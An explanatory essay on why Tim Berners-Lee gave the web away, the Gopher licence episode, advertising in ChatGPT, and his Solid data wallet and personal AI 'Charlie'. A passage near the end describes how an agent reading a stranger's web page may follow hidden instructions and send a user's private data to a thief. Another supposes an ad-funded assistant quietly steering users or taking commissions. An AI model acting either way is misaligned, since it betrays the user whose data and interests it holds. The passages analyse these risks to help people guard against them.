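# Tim Berners-Lee on why he gave the web away and what that means for AI

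## Why Berners-Lee wanted the web to be free

Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, invented the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that runs over the internet. In an essay published by The Guardian on 28 September 2025, he explained why he had persuaded his employer to give the web away. He believed that "it would only work if it worked for everyone", a line MIT News quotes from the essay. He argues that companies that depend on personal data have since taken control of much of the web, and that the same could happen to AI. He thinks regulation and global governance could still take the web back from these companies, if politicians are willing to act.

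Before the web existed, the internet of the 1980s carried e-mail and files between computers, but a reader had to know where a document was and how to fetch it. This was a daily nuisance at CERN, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because most of its physicists worked at universities in other countries. In March 1989 Berners-Lee proposed a solution that used hypertext, which is text with links to other text. The American writer Ted Nelson had coined the word in 1965, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*. Berners-Lee combined hypertext with the network so that a link in one document could lead to a document on any connected computer.

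According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, Berners-Lee had a working server (the program that sends out pages) and browser (the program that fetches and displays them) by the end of 1990. In August 1991 he announced the software on internet newsgroups and asked other programmers to join in. He left CERN in 1994 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a group in which companies and others agree on the web's technical standards. Berners-Lee (2026) says 150 million people used the web in 1998 and roughly 6 billion use it now.

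### What CERN gave up in 1993

Anyone could download the web software from 1991, but CERN still held the rights to it. On 30 April 1993 two of its directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a memo addressed "to whom it may concern", which Dinmore (2023), in *30 years of a free and open Web*, describes as the act that released the web to the public. They put three pieces of software into the public domain:

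- a basic browser that showed pages as lines of plain text
- a basic server
- a library of common code, from which other programmers could build browsers and servers of their own.

CERN gave up all intellectual property rights in this code, both the source that programmers read and the binary form that computers run. Anyone could use, copy, change and redistribute it. Under the published version of the release, CERN (1993), the code came with no warranty.

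The directors' stated reason was narrower than the one in the Guardian essay. They wrote that CERN's intention was "to further compatibility, common practices, and standards", and that the release set no precedent for other CERN software. Berners-Lee (1993), in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*, passed both points on to internet mailing lists a week later. He gave a similar practical reason of his own, that shared code would spare people from having to "reinvent the wheel", but he also spoke of sharing knowledge "without discrimination as to who or where in the world you are". He therefore already had the idea of a web for everyone in 1993, long before his 2025 account, though CERN's directors did not sign the release for that reason.

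According to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*, which draws on a book by Berners-Lee's colleague Robert Cailliau, CERN's managers first considered charging 100 to 200 Swiss francs per package for the software. They dropped the idea because the web had too few users for the fees to cover the administration. Later Berners-Lee considered a GNU licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to grant the same freedoms with it. CERN feared that large computer companies would ignore the web if they saw any legal risk in it, so it put the software in the public domain instead.

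Within eighteen months, CERN noticed a weakness in putting code in the public domain. Because nobody owns it, a company can improve it and sell the result as a closed product. François Flückiger, who took over the web team when Berners-Lee left, announced on 15 November 1994 that CERN would keep the copyright in the next version of its server but let everyone use and modify it for free. He wanted to stop third parties from turning free software into proprietary software, and to make sure that CERN got the credit. Smith and Flückiger admit in *Licensing the Web* that this only half worked. The licence let people publish modified versions under any terms they chose, provided they credited CERN, which left room for what the two call "more subtle forms" of appropriation.

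### The argument from universality

Berners-Lee argues in the essay that the web is valuable only if it can hold everything, since readers who expect to find only half of what they need will look elsewhere. It can hold everything only if everyone can use it and wants to, because users supply the pages. A price would keep some of them out, so he concludes that he could not have asked people to "pay for each search or upload", a phrase iRights.info quotes from the essay.

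The step about price is open to question, because telephone networks also gain value with every person who joins, and they reached nearly every household in rich countries while charging for each call. But a network with few members offers a newcomer very little, so even a small fee can exceed what joining is worth. The web was in that position in 1993, with perhaps a hundred sites. On this reading, the argument gives a strong reason to make a new network free and a weaker one to keep it free after everybody has joined, a distinction Berners-Lee does not draw.

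The essay's use of the word "free" also blurs the difference between what users do, such as searching and uploading, and what the 1993 memo covered, which was software for people who build browsers and run servers.

### Three meanings of "free"

Berners-Lee wants the web to be free of royalties, so that anyone can write a browser or open a site without paying him. He also wants it to be free of charge for the people who read and post, and free of any dominant company that could set the terms for everyone else.

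CERN's memo guaranteed only that the web would be free of royalties. In his 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, Berners-Lee describes it as permission for anyone to create a server or browser and "to give it away or sell it". The memo did not require publishers to open their pages to people who had not paid.

The memo didn't protect the web from a dominant company either, although fear of one was part of the reason for it. Mark Fischetti, who wrote *Weaving the Web* with Berners-Lee, writes in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* (2013) that by 1993 some groups were positioning themselves to turn the web into a commercial monopoly. The main suspect was the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which made the Mosaic browser. Berners-Lee and CERN bet that hundreds of independent programmers with free code would always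 stay ahead of any single company. In 2013 Fischetti thought they had been right, since not even Microsoft had out-developed those programmers.

That verdict is fair for the software. But the platforms Berners-Lee now complains about did not need to own the web's code. They built services on top of it and kept the users' data, which the 1993 terms could not govern. He can therefore be proud of the release and unhappy with the result without contradicting himself.

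### The Gopher comparison

Gopher is the best historical test of what a fee would have done to the web. A small team at the University of Minnesota released this rival system in 1991. Users picked a line from a numbered menu and got a document or another menu, sometimes from a different computer. Gopher was simple to install and, for two years, far more popular than the web.

The university announced licence fees for Gopher in February 1993, according to W3C's timeline, and by 11 March users were arguing over the terms on Gopher's newsgroup. Reading stayed free, as did the server software for schools and non-profit bodies, but companies had to pay to run a server. In *FYI*, Franks (1993), a mathematician at Northwestern University, understood this to mean $5,000 a year plus 7.5% of gross receipts, more than any scholarly journal could afford, and called it a golden opportunity for "the WWW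 people". CERN's directors signed their memo seven weeks later.

In a passage of *Weaving the Web* that FOLDOC's *gopher* (2001) reproduces, Berners-Lee calls the fee "an act of treason" against the academic and internet communities. In his view, even if the university never collected any money, reserving the right to charge made the technology too risky to use. He writes that "Industry dropped gopher like a hot potato."

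The traffic figures fit this account badly. Gray (1996), in *Web Growth Summary*, counted web sites with an automatic program and set the results beside the statistics of NSFNET, then the main internet backbone in the United States:

| Month | Web sites | Web, share of backbone traffic | Gopher, share of backbone traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| December 1993 | 623 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
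| June 1994 | 2,738 | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| March 1995 | no count | 23.9% | 2.5% |

Gopher's share more than doubled in the year after the fee. Server counts also rose, but they depend heavily on who was counting. Kleeberg (1994), in *Current number of Gopher Servers*, had a figure of 3,425 for January 1994. Replies to his question that autumn gave 4,809, from a list that counted every service on a machine separately, and 2,046, from the university's own register. Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, cites 6,958 for April 1994. That is more than twice the number of web sites that Gray found two months later, so Gopher was probably still ahead of the web a year after the fee that supposedly killed it. By the autumn its lead was no longer clear, because the university's register listed fewer Gopher servers than the number of web sites Gray had counted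 in June.

The traffic shares are also an imperfect measure of use. Lee points out that they overstate how much people used the web, because a web page usually consists of several files. They also overstate the use of Gopher, because web browsers could open Gopher menus. Berners-Lee noted in *Latest NSFnet trends* (June 1993) that some Gopher traffic came from programs such as Mosaic, and that nobody could easily tell how much.

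Mosaic is the main competing explanation. NCSA released the first test version in February 1993, the same month W3C gives for the Gopher fee, and had versions for Windows and Macintosh by September. Mosaic showed pictures inside the text and let people point and click. Members of the Gopher team interviewed for MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* said that images mattered a good deal, which became bearable when modem speeds doubled in 1994. Hypertext itself probably mattered less than people assume, since Lee argues that Gopher was also a form of hypertext, with its links in menus instead of in the documents. Khare (1998), in *Who Killed Gopher?*, credits the web's extensibility. Anybody could add a new type of content to the web without waiting for a committee to approve it, whereas Gopher relied on a fixed table of one-letter codes.

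Some of these technical advantages may have come from the licence. Gopher's core team of six also had to answer the university's computer help line, and they depended on volunteers for improvements. Many of those volunteers felt betrayed when the university asked for money. Bob Alberti, one of the six, told MinnPost that the affair "socially killed Gopher". Lee similarly argues that the fee, by drawing a line between commercial and educational users, put off outside developers who might have closed the gap with Mosaic, though he declines to name any single cause. Meanwhile, companies were moving onto the web, and commercial addresses rose from 1.5% of the web sites Gray counted in June 1993 to half by January 1996.

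So the fee probably did hurt Gopher, but more slowly than Berners-Lee remembers, and more through its effect on programmers and companies than on readers. It is impossible to say how much, because Mosaic arrived at the same time. Gopher never charged its readers, so its decline is evidence only about royalties, not about what would have happened if readers had to pay a penny a page on the web.

### The missing payment system

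Several critics think that users should have been charged the penny, or that the web should at least have made charging possible. Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the code for an early pop-up advertisement in the 1990s, made this case in *The Internet's Original Sin*, published in The Atlantic in 2014. He argued that young web companies had no easy way to charge, so they fell back on advertising, and the need to make advertisements worth more drove them to watch their users ever more closely. Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote Mosaic and later co-founded the browser company Netscape, has also used the phrase "original sin" for the failure to build payment into the browser.

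Ted Nelson's complaint about the web's design is older and more fundamental. In Xanadu, the hypertext system he worked on for decades, every quotation was to stay connected to its source so that a reader's small payment could reach each author. Web links run in only one direction, and a page holds no record of who has copied from it. Nelson complains that the web has "no version management, no rights management". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, took this up in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, arguing that two-way links would have let ordinary people earn money from the information that large companies now collect from them for free.

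The critics object to the expectation that reading should be free and to a design that made it hard to charge. These objections don't count against the 1993 memo, because a royalty-free browser could still have had a payment button.

Berners-Lee says he never opposed commerce. Times Higher Education's *Web driver issues free ticket to ride* quotes his comparison of the web's standards with a public road, along which people reach all sorts of private businesses. He objects to the reverse, private roads with tolls on the way to public buildings, which he calls "a commercial throttle". In TechRadar's *It is hard to imagine a big tech company agreeing to share*, published in 2026, he also says that giving up personal data instead of paying does not fit his vision of a free web.

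The technical record mostly supports him. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, has a numbered code for each kind of reply (404 means "not found"), and Berners-Lee's early drafts already included 402, "payment required". A server would send it with a list of accepted payment methods, and the browser would repeat the request with the charge authorised. The later standard kept the number but reserved it for future use. W3C then spent years on a general method for extending HTTP, with payments as one intended use, but Khare reports that it never got beyond an experiment. In 1999 a W3C group drafted a common format for links that carried a small fee, but the consortium dropped that work as well.

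A working payment system might not have kept advertising small. Gopher had no way of charging readers either, and it did not fill up with advertisements. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, told MinnPost that he knew the web had won when he saw a web address on the side of a bus. He said the web was about advertising, and Gopher "was not good for advertising". Zuckerman concedes that advertising opened the web to people who could not or would not pay, the same people Berners-Lee's argument from universality was meant to bring in.

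## How advertising and data collection took over the web, and whether AI is following

Berners-Lee thinks advertising is only part of what went wrong with the web. Across The Guardian's *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (2025) and a November 2025 interview with The Verge's podcast Decoder, *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn't think AI will destroy the web*, he describes how one company comes to dominate each market, stores its users' data where rivals cannot reach it, and uses or sells the data to target advertising. The company then tunes its service to hold people's attention. He fears that AI companies will do the same.

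### How a few companies captured the web

Berners-Lee told The Verge that markets built on networks "end up with monopolies". He gave Google's Chrome browser and its search engine as examples, and said there was now "basically one social network" and one marketplace. People join a network because others are already on it, so the biggest one attracts most newcomers. Julian Lucas, in The New Yorker's *Tim Berners-Lee Invented the World Wide Web* (2025), draws on Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, to describe what happened next. Once platforms had become indispensable, they squeezed the sellers who depended on them, showed advertising and made it increasingly hard to leave. They also bought out rivals. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon acquired more than a thousand firms between 2007 and 2018.

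"One social network" is an exaggeration, since Berners-Lee compared TikTok with YouTube in the same interview. Not every network ends up with an owner, either. He praised podcasts because any podcast app can play any podcast. In the 1990s he persuaded browser makers to support a single web, arguing that many little webs would each die. So the pull towards one big network helped the web as much as it later helped the platforms. But anyone could build on the web's standards, whereas a platform's owner decides who may connect to it.

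Platforms protect their position by keeping data to themselves. In the Guardian essay, Berners-Lee asks why his readers' smartwatch data goes to one "silo" and their credit card data to another, in different formats, and why their YouTube comments and Facebook posts are stored separately. He accepts that people have some control over what they store with Apple, Google or Microsoft, but they cannot keep Apple's data in Google's cloud. Microsoft is a partial exception because it lets customers save files to Dropbox. Anyone who leaves a platform may have to abandon years of posts and purchases. Berners-Lee also told The Verge that publishers such as the BBC and The New York Times push readers from the web into apps because "they can track you better".

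Berners-Lee (2017) described the business model of many websites as free content in exchange for personal data. In his 2025 essay he goes further, writing that platforms sell the data, even if anonymised, to "actors we never intended it to reach", who use it to target people with content and advertising. This conflates two businesses. Data brokers sell personal records, but Google and Meta mostly keep theirs and sell advertisers the chance to reach a certain kind of person. The distinction matters for AI because a company can promise never to sell its users' data and still make money from it.

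A service that shows advertisements usually earns more the longer people stay. Berners-Lee says TikTok's designers optimise its AI to keep people on the platform, and in the essay he calls such algorithms "addictive by design". He was already complaining in 2017 of "very finely trained AIs that figure out how to distract" people, a remark that Slashdot's *Tim Berners-Lee on the Future of the Web* reproduces from an earlier Guardian interview. But he also says he can stop scrolling on YouTube, which also relies on advertising. His example suggests that advertising gives a company a reason to make its service addictive but does not force it to.

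His claim that these algorithms damage teenagers' mental health is the most disputed part of the account. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. That is a correlation, which may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Later that year a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued the opposite in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents, replied in Nature that researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and found small, mixed or no associations. Much of this research also measures time spent on social media rather than the effects of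 the ranking algorithms that Berners-Lee blames.

### Attention and intention

Berners-Lee accepts advertising and subscriptions, which he told The Verge had always been important to the web. He objects to making people exchange their personal data for services, and to services that people struggle to stop using. In May 2026 he raised the second objection with the advertising industry. According to Digiday's *Overheard at IAB Tech Lab Summit*, he said that platforms should excite users "by being collaborative", not by making them angry.

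Nick Stringer, a former director of regulatory affairs at the UK's Internet Advertising Bureau, finds the same position in Berners-Lee's memoir. He writes in New Digital Age that Berners-Lee dislikes the collection of data across different sites to personalise advertising, but does not reject advertising itself. Companies often collect this data with third-party cookies, small files that someone other than the site's owner places in a reader's browser to recognise the reader on other sites. On this view, an advertisement for running shoes would be acceptable on a page about marathons, but not on a newspaper's site if it appeared there because of what the reader had looked at the day before.

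Berners-Lee wants an "intention economy", in which technology helps people do what they had already set out to do. In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, an article for his publisher, he contrasts this with an attention economy, in which services distract people to "capture our eyeballs for advertisers". The writer Doc Searls used the term "intention economy" as the title of a 2012 book about markets in which buyers announce what they want and sellers compete to supply it. For example, a runner who needed shoes would state a size and a budget and receive offers, and shoe companies would no longer pay to interrupt whatever the runner was watching.

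For decades, search engines have sold advertising based on people's intentions, because a search for "running shoes" suggests that someone wants to buy them. OpenAI now makes a similar pitch to marketers. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it says that people come to ChatGPT with "clear goals" and explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". An assistant funded by advertisers can serve those goals well until the best answer for the user differs from the best one for the advertiser. Whether AI serves people's intentions as Berners-Lee hopes therefore depends on who controls the data and whom the AI works for, which is why he wants a personal AI with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer.

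### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February 2026, with adults in the United States who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. By 31 August it was selling them at an annualised rate of $1 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, and the advertisements were available in 89 countries. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, but its own figure of 63 countries in September plus the 26 new ones makes 89.)

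Market dominance is the weakest part of the parallel. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) calls it "the world's largest AI-native consumer platform". But a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to someone because their friends use it. Berners-Lee calls the AI industry "fiercely competitive" in the Guardian essay. Advertising could create a network effect, because users attract advertisers, whose money pays for a free service that attracts more users. But The Information reports that ChatGPT had only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

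The parallel is closer for data. A social network infers what people want from what they click on, whereas people tell a chatbot directly, often with their reasons. ChatGPT can also remember past conversations, so the longer people use it, the more they lose by switching to a rival that lacks those memories.

OpenAI now uses this data for advertising. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matched advertisements during the test to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this matching happens outside the system that writes the reply. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements with similar embeddings. A language model also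 reads the chat and suggests advertisements.

OpenAI set out its limits in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and at the launch in February:

- Advertisements carry a label, stay separate from the answer and do not influence it.
- Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no chats or personal details, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
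- Users can turn off personalisation and delete the data behind it. Free users can refuse advertisements altogether, but then they get fewer messages a day.
- During the test, OpenAI showed no advertisements to users who said they were under 18, or whom it predicted to be, and none near topics such as health or politics.
- OpenAI does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it.

These rules meet Berners-Lee's complaint about the sale of data. They only partly meet his complaint about trading data for access, since people can keep their past chats from being used to match advertisements to them but must accept fewer messages to avoid advertisements entirely. OpenAI has also adopted standard online advertising tools. In its August announcement, it describes its "Pixel" as an important foundation for measuring and improving campaigns. An advertising pixel is code on an advertiser's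 website that reports visitors' activity there to the advertising platform. OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers does not cover the data it receives from their websites, and collecting that data comes close to the tracking across sites that Berners-Lee objects to.

Meta had already gone further. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. It made exceptions for some sensitive subjects and some regions, including the European Union. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported, though it already showed them with the AI summaries in its search results.

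Chatbots are less likely to copy the endless feed. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as sales, so OpenAI has less to gain from keeping people in a conversation and more to gain from getting them to buy something. The danger then is that the assistant will steer people's decisions. OpenAI's promise that advertising does not influence answers guards against this, but its newer products bring the advertiser further into the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can chat with after clicking on an advertisement. OpenAI also says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually means that the advertisement resembles the material around it.

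An experiment by Tang and colleagues, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), suggests why it matters to keep advertisements separate from answers. They gave 179 people a chatbot that had no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones, and they wove the advertisements into the answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly, but found the advertising manipulative once they learned of it. ChatGPT labels its advertisements and puts them below the answer, so the experiment does not show that they mislead anyone. OpenAI reported in March that users rarely dismissed them and that its measures of trust had not changed, but it gave no numbers. Users may also leave an advertisement alone because they have not noticed it.

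### Who pays for AI

The best argument against the parallel is that advertising pays for very little of AI. When OpenAI announced at the end of August that its annualised advertising revenue was $1 billion, it was on course for total annualised revenue of more than $40 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, so advertising brought in at most 2.5% of the total. OpenAI's target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of the year would be about 6% of that total. Meta, by comparison, earns almost all its revenue from advertising.

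The rest of OpenAI's income comes mainly from subscriptions, businesses, and developers who pay based on how much they use its models. These customers can leave if the product stops serving them, which gives OpenAI a reason to look after them that a free social network never had. Its rival Anthropic used the difference as a selling point and ran Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI's move into advertising.

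But advertising reaches more people than its share of revenue suggests. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, just over 4%, paid for Plus or Pro. Nearly everyone else used ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI now wants to earn money from them through advertising. Go subscribers also see advertisements, even though they pay. At the end of August, advertising was bringing in roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user, so it has plenty of room to grow. Google and Facebook also built their audiences before they built large advertising businesses. OpenAI's accounts show that it does not depend on advertising yet, but not whether it will.

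### When machines read the web for people

Berners-Lee has a second warning about AI and advertising, which at first seems to contradict his other one. At the Financial Times's Future of AI Summit in London in November 2025, he said that if LLMs read all the web pages and people only ask the LLMs, "the whole ad-based business model of the web starts to fall apart". MediaPost's *Tim Berners-Lee Warns AI May Make Web's Ad Model 'Fall Apart'* quotes the remark from the newspaper's report.

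A publisher typically earns money when a reader follows a link, often from a search engine, and sees the advertisements around an article. If a chatbot's answer already includes the facts from the article, the reader has no need to visit and the publisher earns nothing. Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, told The New Yorker that AI companies are "basically free-riding" on other people's work, and asked what incentive creators would have to continue. AI companies would eventually suffer too, because their systems can only summarise news that somebody has reported.

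The Pew Research Center measured part of the effect by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary with its results, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google disputed the method, and the summaries may not explain the whole gap, because they appear more often for long questions than for short ones. The difference is large, though, and the study covered only Google search, which still lists links below its summaries, while a chatbot may not list links at all.

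"Fall apart" is probably too strong for online advertising as a whole. MediaPost cites an industry estimate of $398 billion for the year, and much online advertising appears in search results and social feeds, where it can be seen without anyone visiting a publisher's page. The sites most at risk are those whose value an LLM can extract in a few sentences. According to Digiday, Berners-Lee told the advertising industry in 2026 that factual sites such as news were more exposed than sites about music or poetry.

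He can hold both views because he distinguishes advertising that pays for a page from the surveillance used to target ads. He told the summit that "we need to replace" the present model. But many publishers sell ad space through systems that rely on tracking readers across sites, and advertisers pay more when they know who is looking. Some of the income whose loss worries him therefore comes from tracking, which he would like to end. Stringer likes the memoir but complains in New Digital Age that it never explains who would fund the alternative.

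The two warnings also describe parts of the same shift. Advertisers who once bought space beside an article about running shoes can now buy it below ChatGPT's answer on the same subject. OpenAI gets the money and the advertiser gets the visitor, but the publisher whose review helped shape the answer gets neither unless OpenAI has agreed to pay for its work.

Berners-Lee's suggestions for replacing the lost income include micropayments, which have not become established on the web despite attempts since the 1990s, and licences under which AI companies pay for what they read. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which protects roughly a fifth of all websites from automated attacks, introduced tools that block AI companies from copying pages without permission. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wants AI companies to pay creators, much as Spotify pays musicians. When The Verge's interviewer asked whether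 one company should have that much power, Berners-Lee answered that a centralised monopoly at any level is bad for the web. But a single blog has no bargaining power against Google or OpenAI, so a payment scheme may need an intermediary about as big as Cloudflare to work.

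## An AI that works for its user, with data the user controls

Berners-Lee's main remedy is to take personal data away from the companies that provide services. Each person would keep their own data in a data wallet and decide who may use it, an aim he calls data sovereignty. An AI named Charlie would read the wallet and work only for the wallet's owner. In the article for his publisher, Berners-Lee writes that a personal AI needs our data to be effective, but "for it to be trustworthy, we must have ultimate control".

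### How Solid works

The wallet depends on Solid, an open standard that Berners-Lee began at MIT in 2014. Today, an app that records runs normally stores them on its maker's servers. Under Solid, it would store them in each runner's own data wallet. Earlier texts call the wallet a pod, and Inrupt, the company Berners-Lee co-founded to build products on Solid, now also calls it a vault. The wallet is space on a web server. According to bit-tech (2018), the server can be a device in the user's home or a service run by a provider. Every item in the wallet has a web address, so an app can fetch a run much as a browser fetches a page.

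The Solid Protocol and its companion specifications set out how an app gets in:

1. Each person has a WebID, a web address that stands for them and leads to a short profile. The profile names an identity provider, a service that can confirm who they are.
2. The app sends the user to that provider to log in. The provider gives the app a token to show to the wallet's server, so the app never sees the password.
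3. The app asks the server for an item, such as last month's runs. The server checks the item's access rules, which list who may read it, add to it, change it or edit the rules themselves. If no rule allows the request, the server refuses it.
4. To withdraw permission, the user deletes the rule, and the app's next request fails.

Inrupt's commercial server requires outside AI agents to ask the user for an "Access Grant", which the user can revoke at any time, and it logs every interaction (Devendran, 2026, *ESS Version 3.0*).

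A runner who switches apps would give the new app access to their old runs and revoke the previous app's access, without exporting anything. This works only if both apps record runs in the same format. Revoking access doesn't erase the copies an app has already made, so the user still needs a contract or a privacy law to get those deleted.

Moving the wallet to another provider has proved harder than its designers promised. In 2018 bit-tech reported that users could change providers at any time without interruption. But an item's address includes the server's name, and Devendran acknowledges that when addresses are the only identifiers, changing the domain "silently breaks" every permission that relies on them. Inrupt introduced permanent identifiers in its May 2026 release to fix this.

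### Charlie works for Bob

*Charlie works for Bob* (Berners-Lee, 2017) imagines what an AI could do with such a wallet. Bob is fed up with assistants like Alexa and Siri, which work for other people, so he gets Charlie. When Bob asks who it works for, Charlie replies, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." While Bob is on his exercise bike, Charlie notices that a meeting has moved and suggests a longer workout. It has studied a chef's books to devise a vegan recipe for Saturday's guests, and found a way to save 12% on the ingredients. It has also invested a little money in a start-up, mainly to give Bob something in common with his mother-in-law.

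In the story, Bob trusts Charlie because it works for him, so he lets it see his financial, health and social data. That data helps Charlie do a better job, which makes Bob trust it more. In a podcast interview that Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune, Berners-Lee gave the example of an AI that can combine someone's Amazon purchases with their diet and fitness records, which Siri and Alexa cannot do because each works within its own data silo.

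The weakness of this loop is that Bob can tell whether Charlie's advice is useful, but not whether Charlie is loyal to him. An assistant that found him good recipes while taking a commission from the supermarket would win his trust in the same way. The stakes are high because a useful assistant needs a level of access that Bruce Schneier, a security expert who works for Inrupt, compares in *Privacy for Agentic AI* (2025) to that of an e-mail provider, a social network or a smartphone.

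Bob's wallet also holds information about his vegan relatives and his mother-in-law, who never agreed to share it with Charlie. Data sovereignty is hard to apply to information about several people.

### What Inrupt is building

Inrupt's Charlie, a more modest design, sits between the user and someone else's LLM, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) describes how Charlie reads the question, picks out the relevant data from the wallet, removes anything that directly identifies the user, and then alters the remaining details so that they are close to the truth but not exact. In an AFP interview carried by New Vision, *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), Berners-Lee said that Charlie will "tweak" personal data so that the AI tool gets a picture but can't use it to identify anyone.

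Planning a holiday, an example from The New Yorker's profile, shows what the wallet is meant to add. A couple with children aged seven and ten might want a week by the sea in August. Without a wallet, a chatbot offers general suggestions until the parents type in their dates, their budget and the younger child's nut allergy, and its maker may keep all of this. With a wallet, Charlie could find the free week in their calendar, the budget in their bank records and the allergy in a medical file. It could leave out the family's real names, which the airline would need for the tickets but the LLM wouldn't. It could also change £3,140 to "about £3,000" and describe the children as being of primary-school age, but it could not safely make the allergy less specific.

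ChatGPT and Gemini can already read the e-mail and calendars of users who connect them, so Charlie's advantage may lie less in its access to personal data than in how little of that data it passes to the LLM's maker. In Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie "the most interesting thing in tech"* (2026), Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, describes a trade-off in this protection between the quality of the answer and the accuracy of the data behind it. A small error might matter in a dose of medicine, though it hardly would in a holiday budget.

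By July 2026 developers could build on Solid and companies could buy Inrupt's server, but Inrupt had not opened Charlie to the public. The first enterprise version of the server came out in November 2020 (Fortune, 2020), and the tools for building wallets on it became generally available in December 2024 (Pirie, 2024, *Simplified Data Deletion and Querying in Inrupt's Version 2.3 Release*). Inrupt's statements about Charlie have been inconsistent. Its account of Web Summit 2025 said Charlie was "here now", but in June 2026 the company wrote that "Charlie is coming". Inrupt's product page, *Meet Charlie*, invites people to join a newsletter and says Charlie will "soon be available" through organisations they already trust. Berners-Lee was more cautious than his company in November 2025, when he told The Verge that wallets for everybody would be ready "in a year or so".

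### Can altered details still identify someone?

Removing names from data does little to protect people's privacy, because a few ordinary facts can single a person out. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, in *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them, and making the data less precise helped only a little.

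LLMs have made this detective work much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used LLMs to link anonymous accounts to other profiles by analyzing what people had written. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct, while the best older method found almost none. Charlie's users should be harder to identify, because the people in the study had posted freely in public and nobody had altered their details. But someone who consults an LLM every day also leaves a long record of what they wrote.

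Repetition can undo the alterations too. Suppose Charlie adds a fresh random error to the family's budget with each request, typically £200 either way. Averaging *n* requests shrinks the typical error to £200 divided by the square root of *n*, or £40 after 25 requests. Charlie could send the same false figure every time, but then the figure would link the requests to each other. Computer scientists use differential privacy to put a mathematical limit on how much repeated answers can reveal. Inrupt says in its June account that the model never gets "a precise bead on the individual", but gives no such limit. If the parents use Charlie through their own ChatGPT account, OpenAI can identify them through it.

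Thieves are a separate danger. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warned in 2025 against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out, all at once. A stranger can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them. The Charlie of 2017 would have all three, so it could send Bob's data to a thief even if nobody had designed it to.

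### The duty of a doctor or lawyer

Berners-Lee wants Charlie to promise to serve its user's interests, as a doctor or lawyer does. He told The Verge that these professionals "take oaths and are culturally bound" to act in the interests of the client, "not of the person who pays them". In law this is a duty of loyalty, and someone who owes it is a fiduciary. A lawyer must put the client's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest unless the client agrees to them, and keep the client's secrets. Doctors owe duties of care and confidentiality, but countries differ on how far they treat doctors as fiduciaries.

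Penalties, as well as oaths and culture, help keep these professionals honest. A client can sue a disloyal lawyer, a court can make the lawyer hand over any profit, and a professional body can end the lawyer's career. Courts also generally can't force lawyers to reveal what their clients told them in confidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointed out in July 2025 that people's conversations with ChatGPT have no such protection.

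Software has no licence to lose, so a company would have to owe the duty on Charlie's behalf. That could be the bank that offers Charlie, its developer Inrupt, or the AI company whose model writes the answer. A law or contract would have to specify which company is responsible and define what counts as a conflict of interest, such as a commission from a hotel. Users would also need evidence of disloyalty. Inrupt's log could show that an agent had read a medical file without permission, but not why Charlie preferred one hotel to another. To detect that kind of bias, independent testers would have to send Charlie many similar requests and compare the answers.

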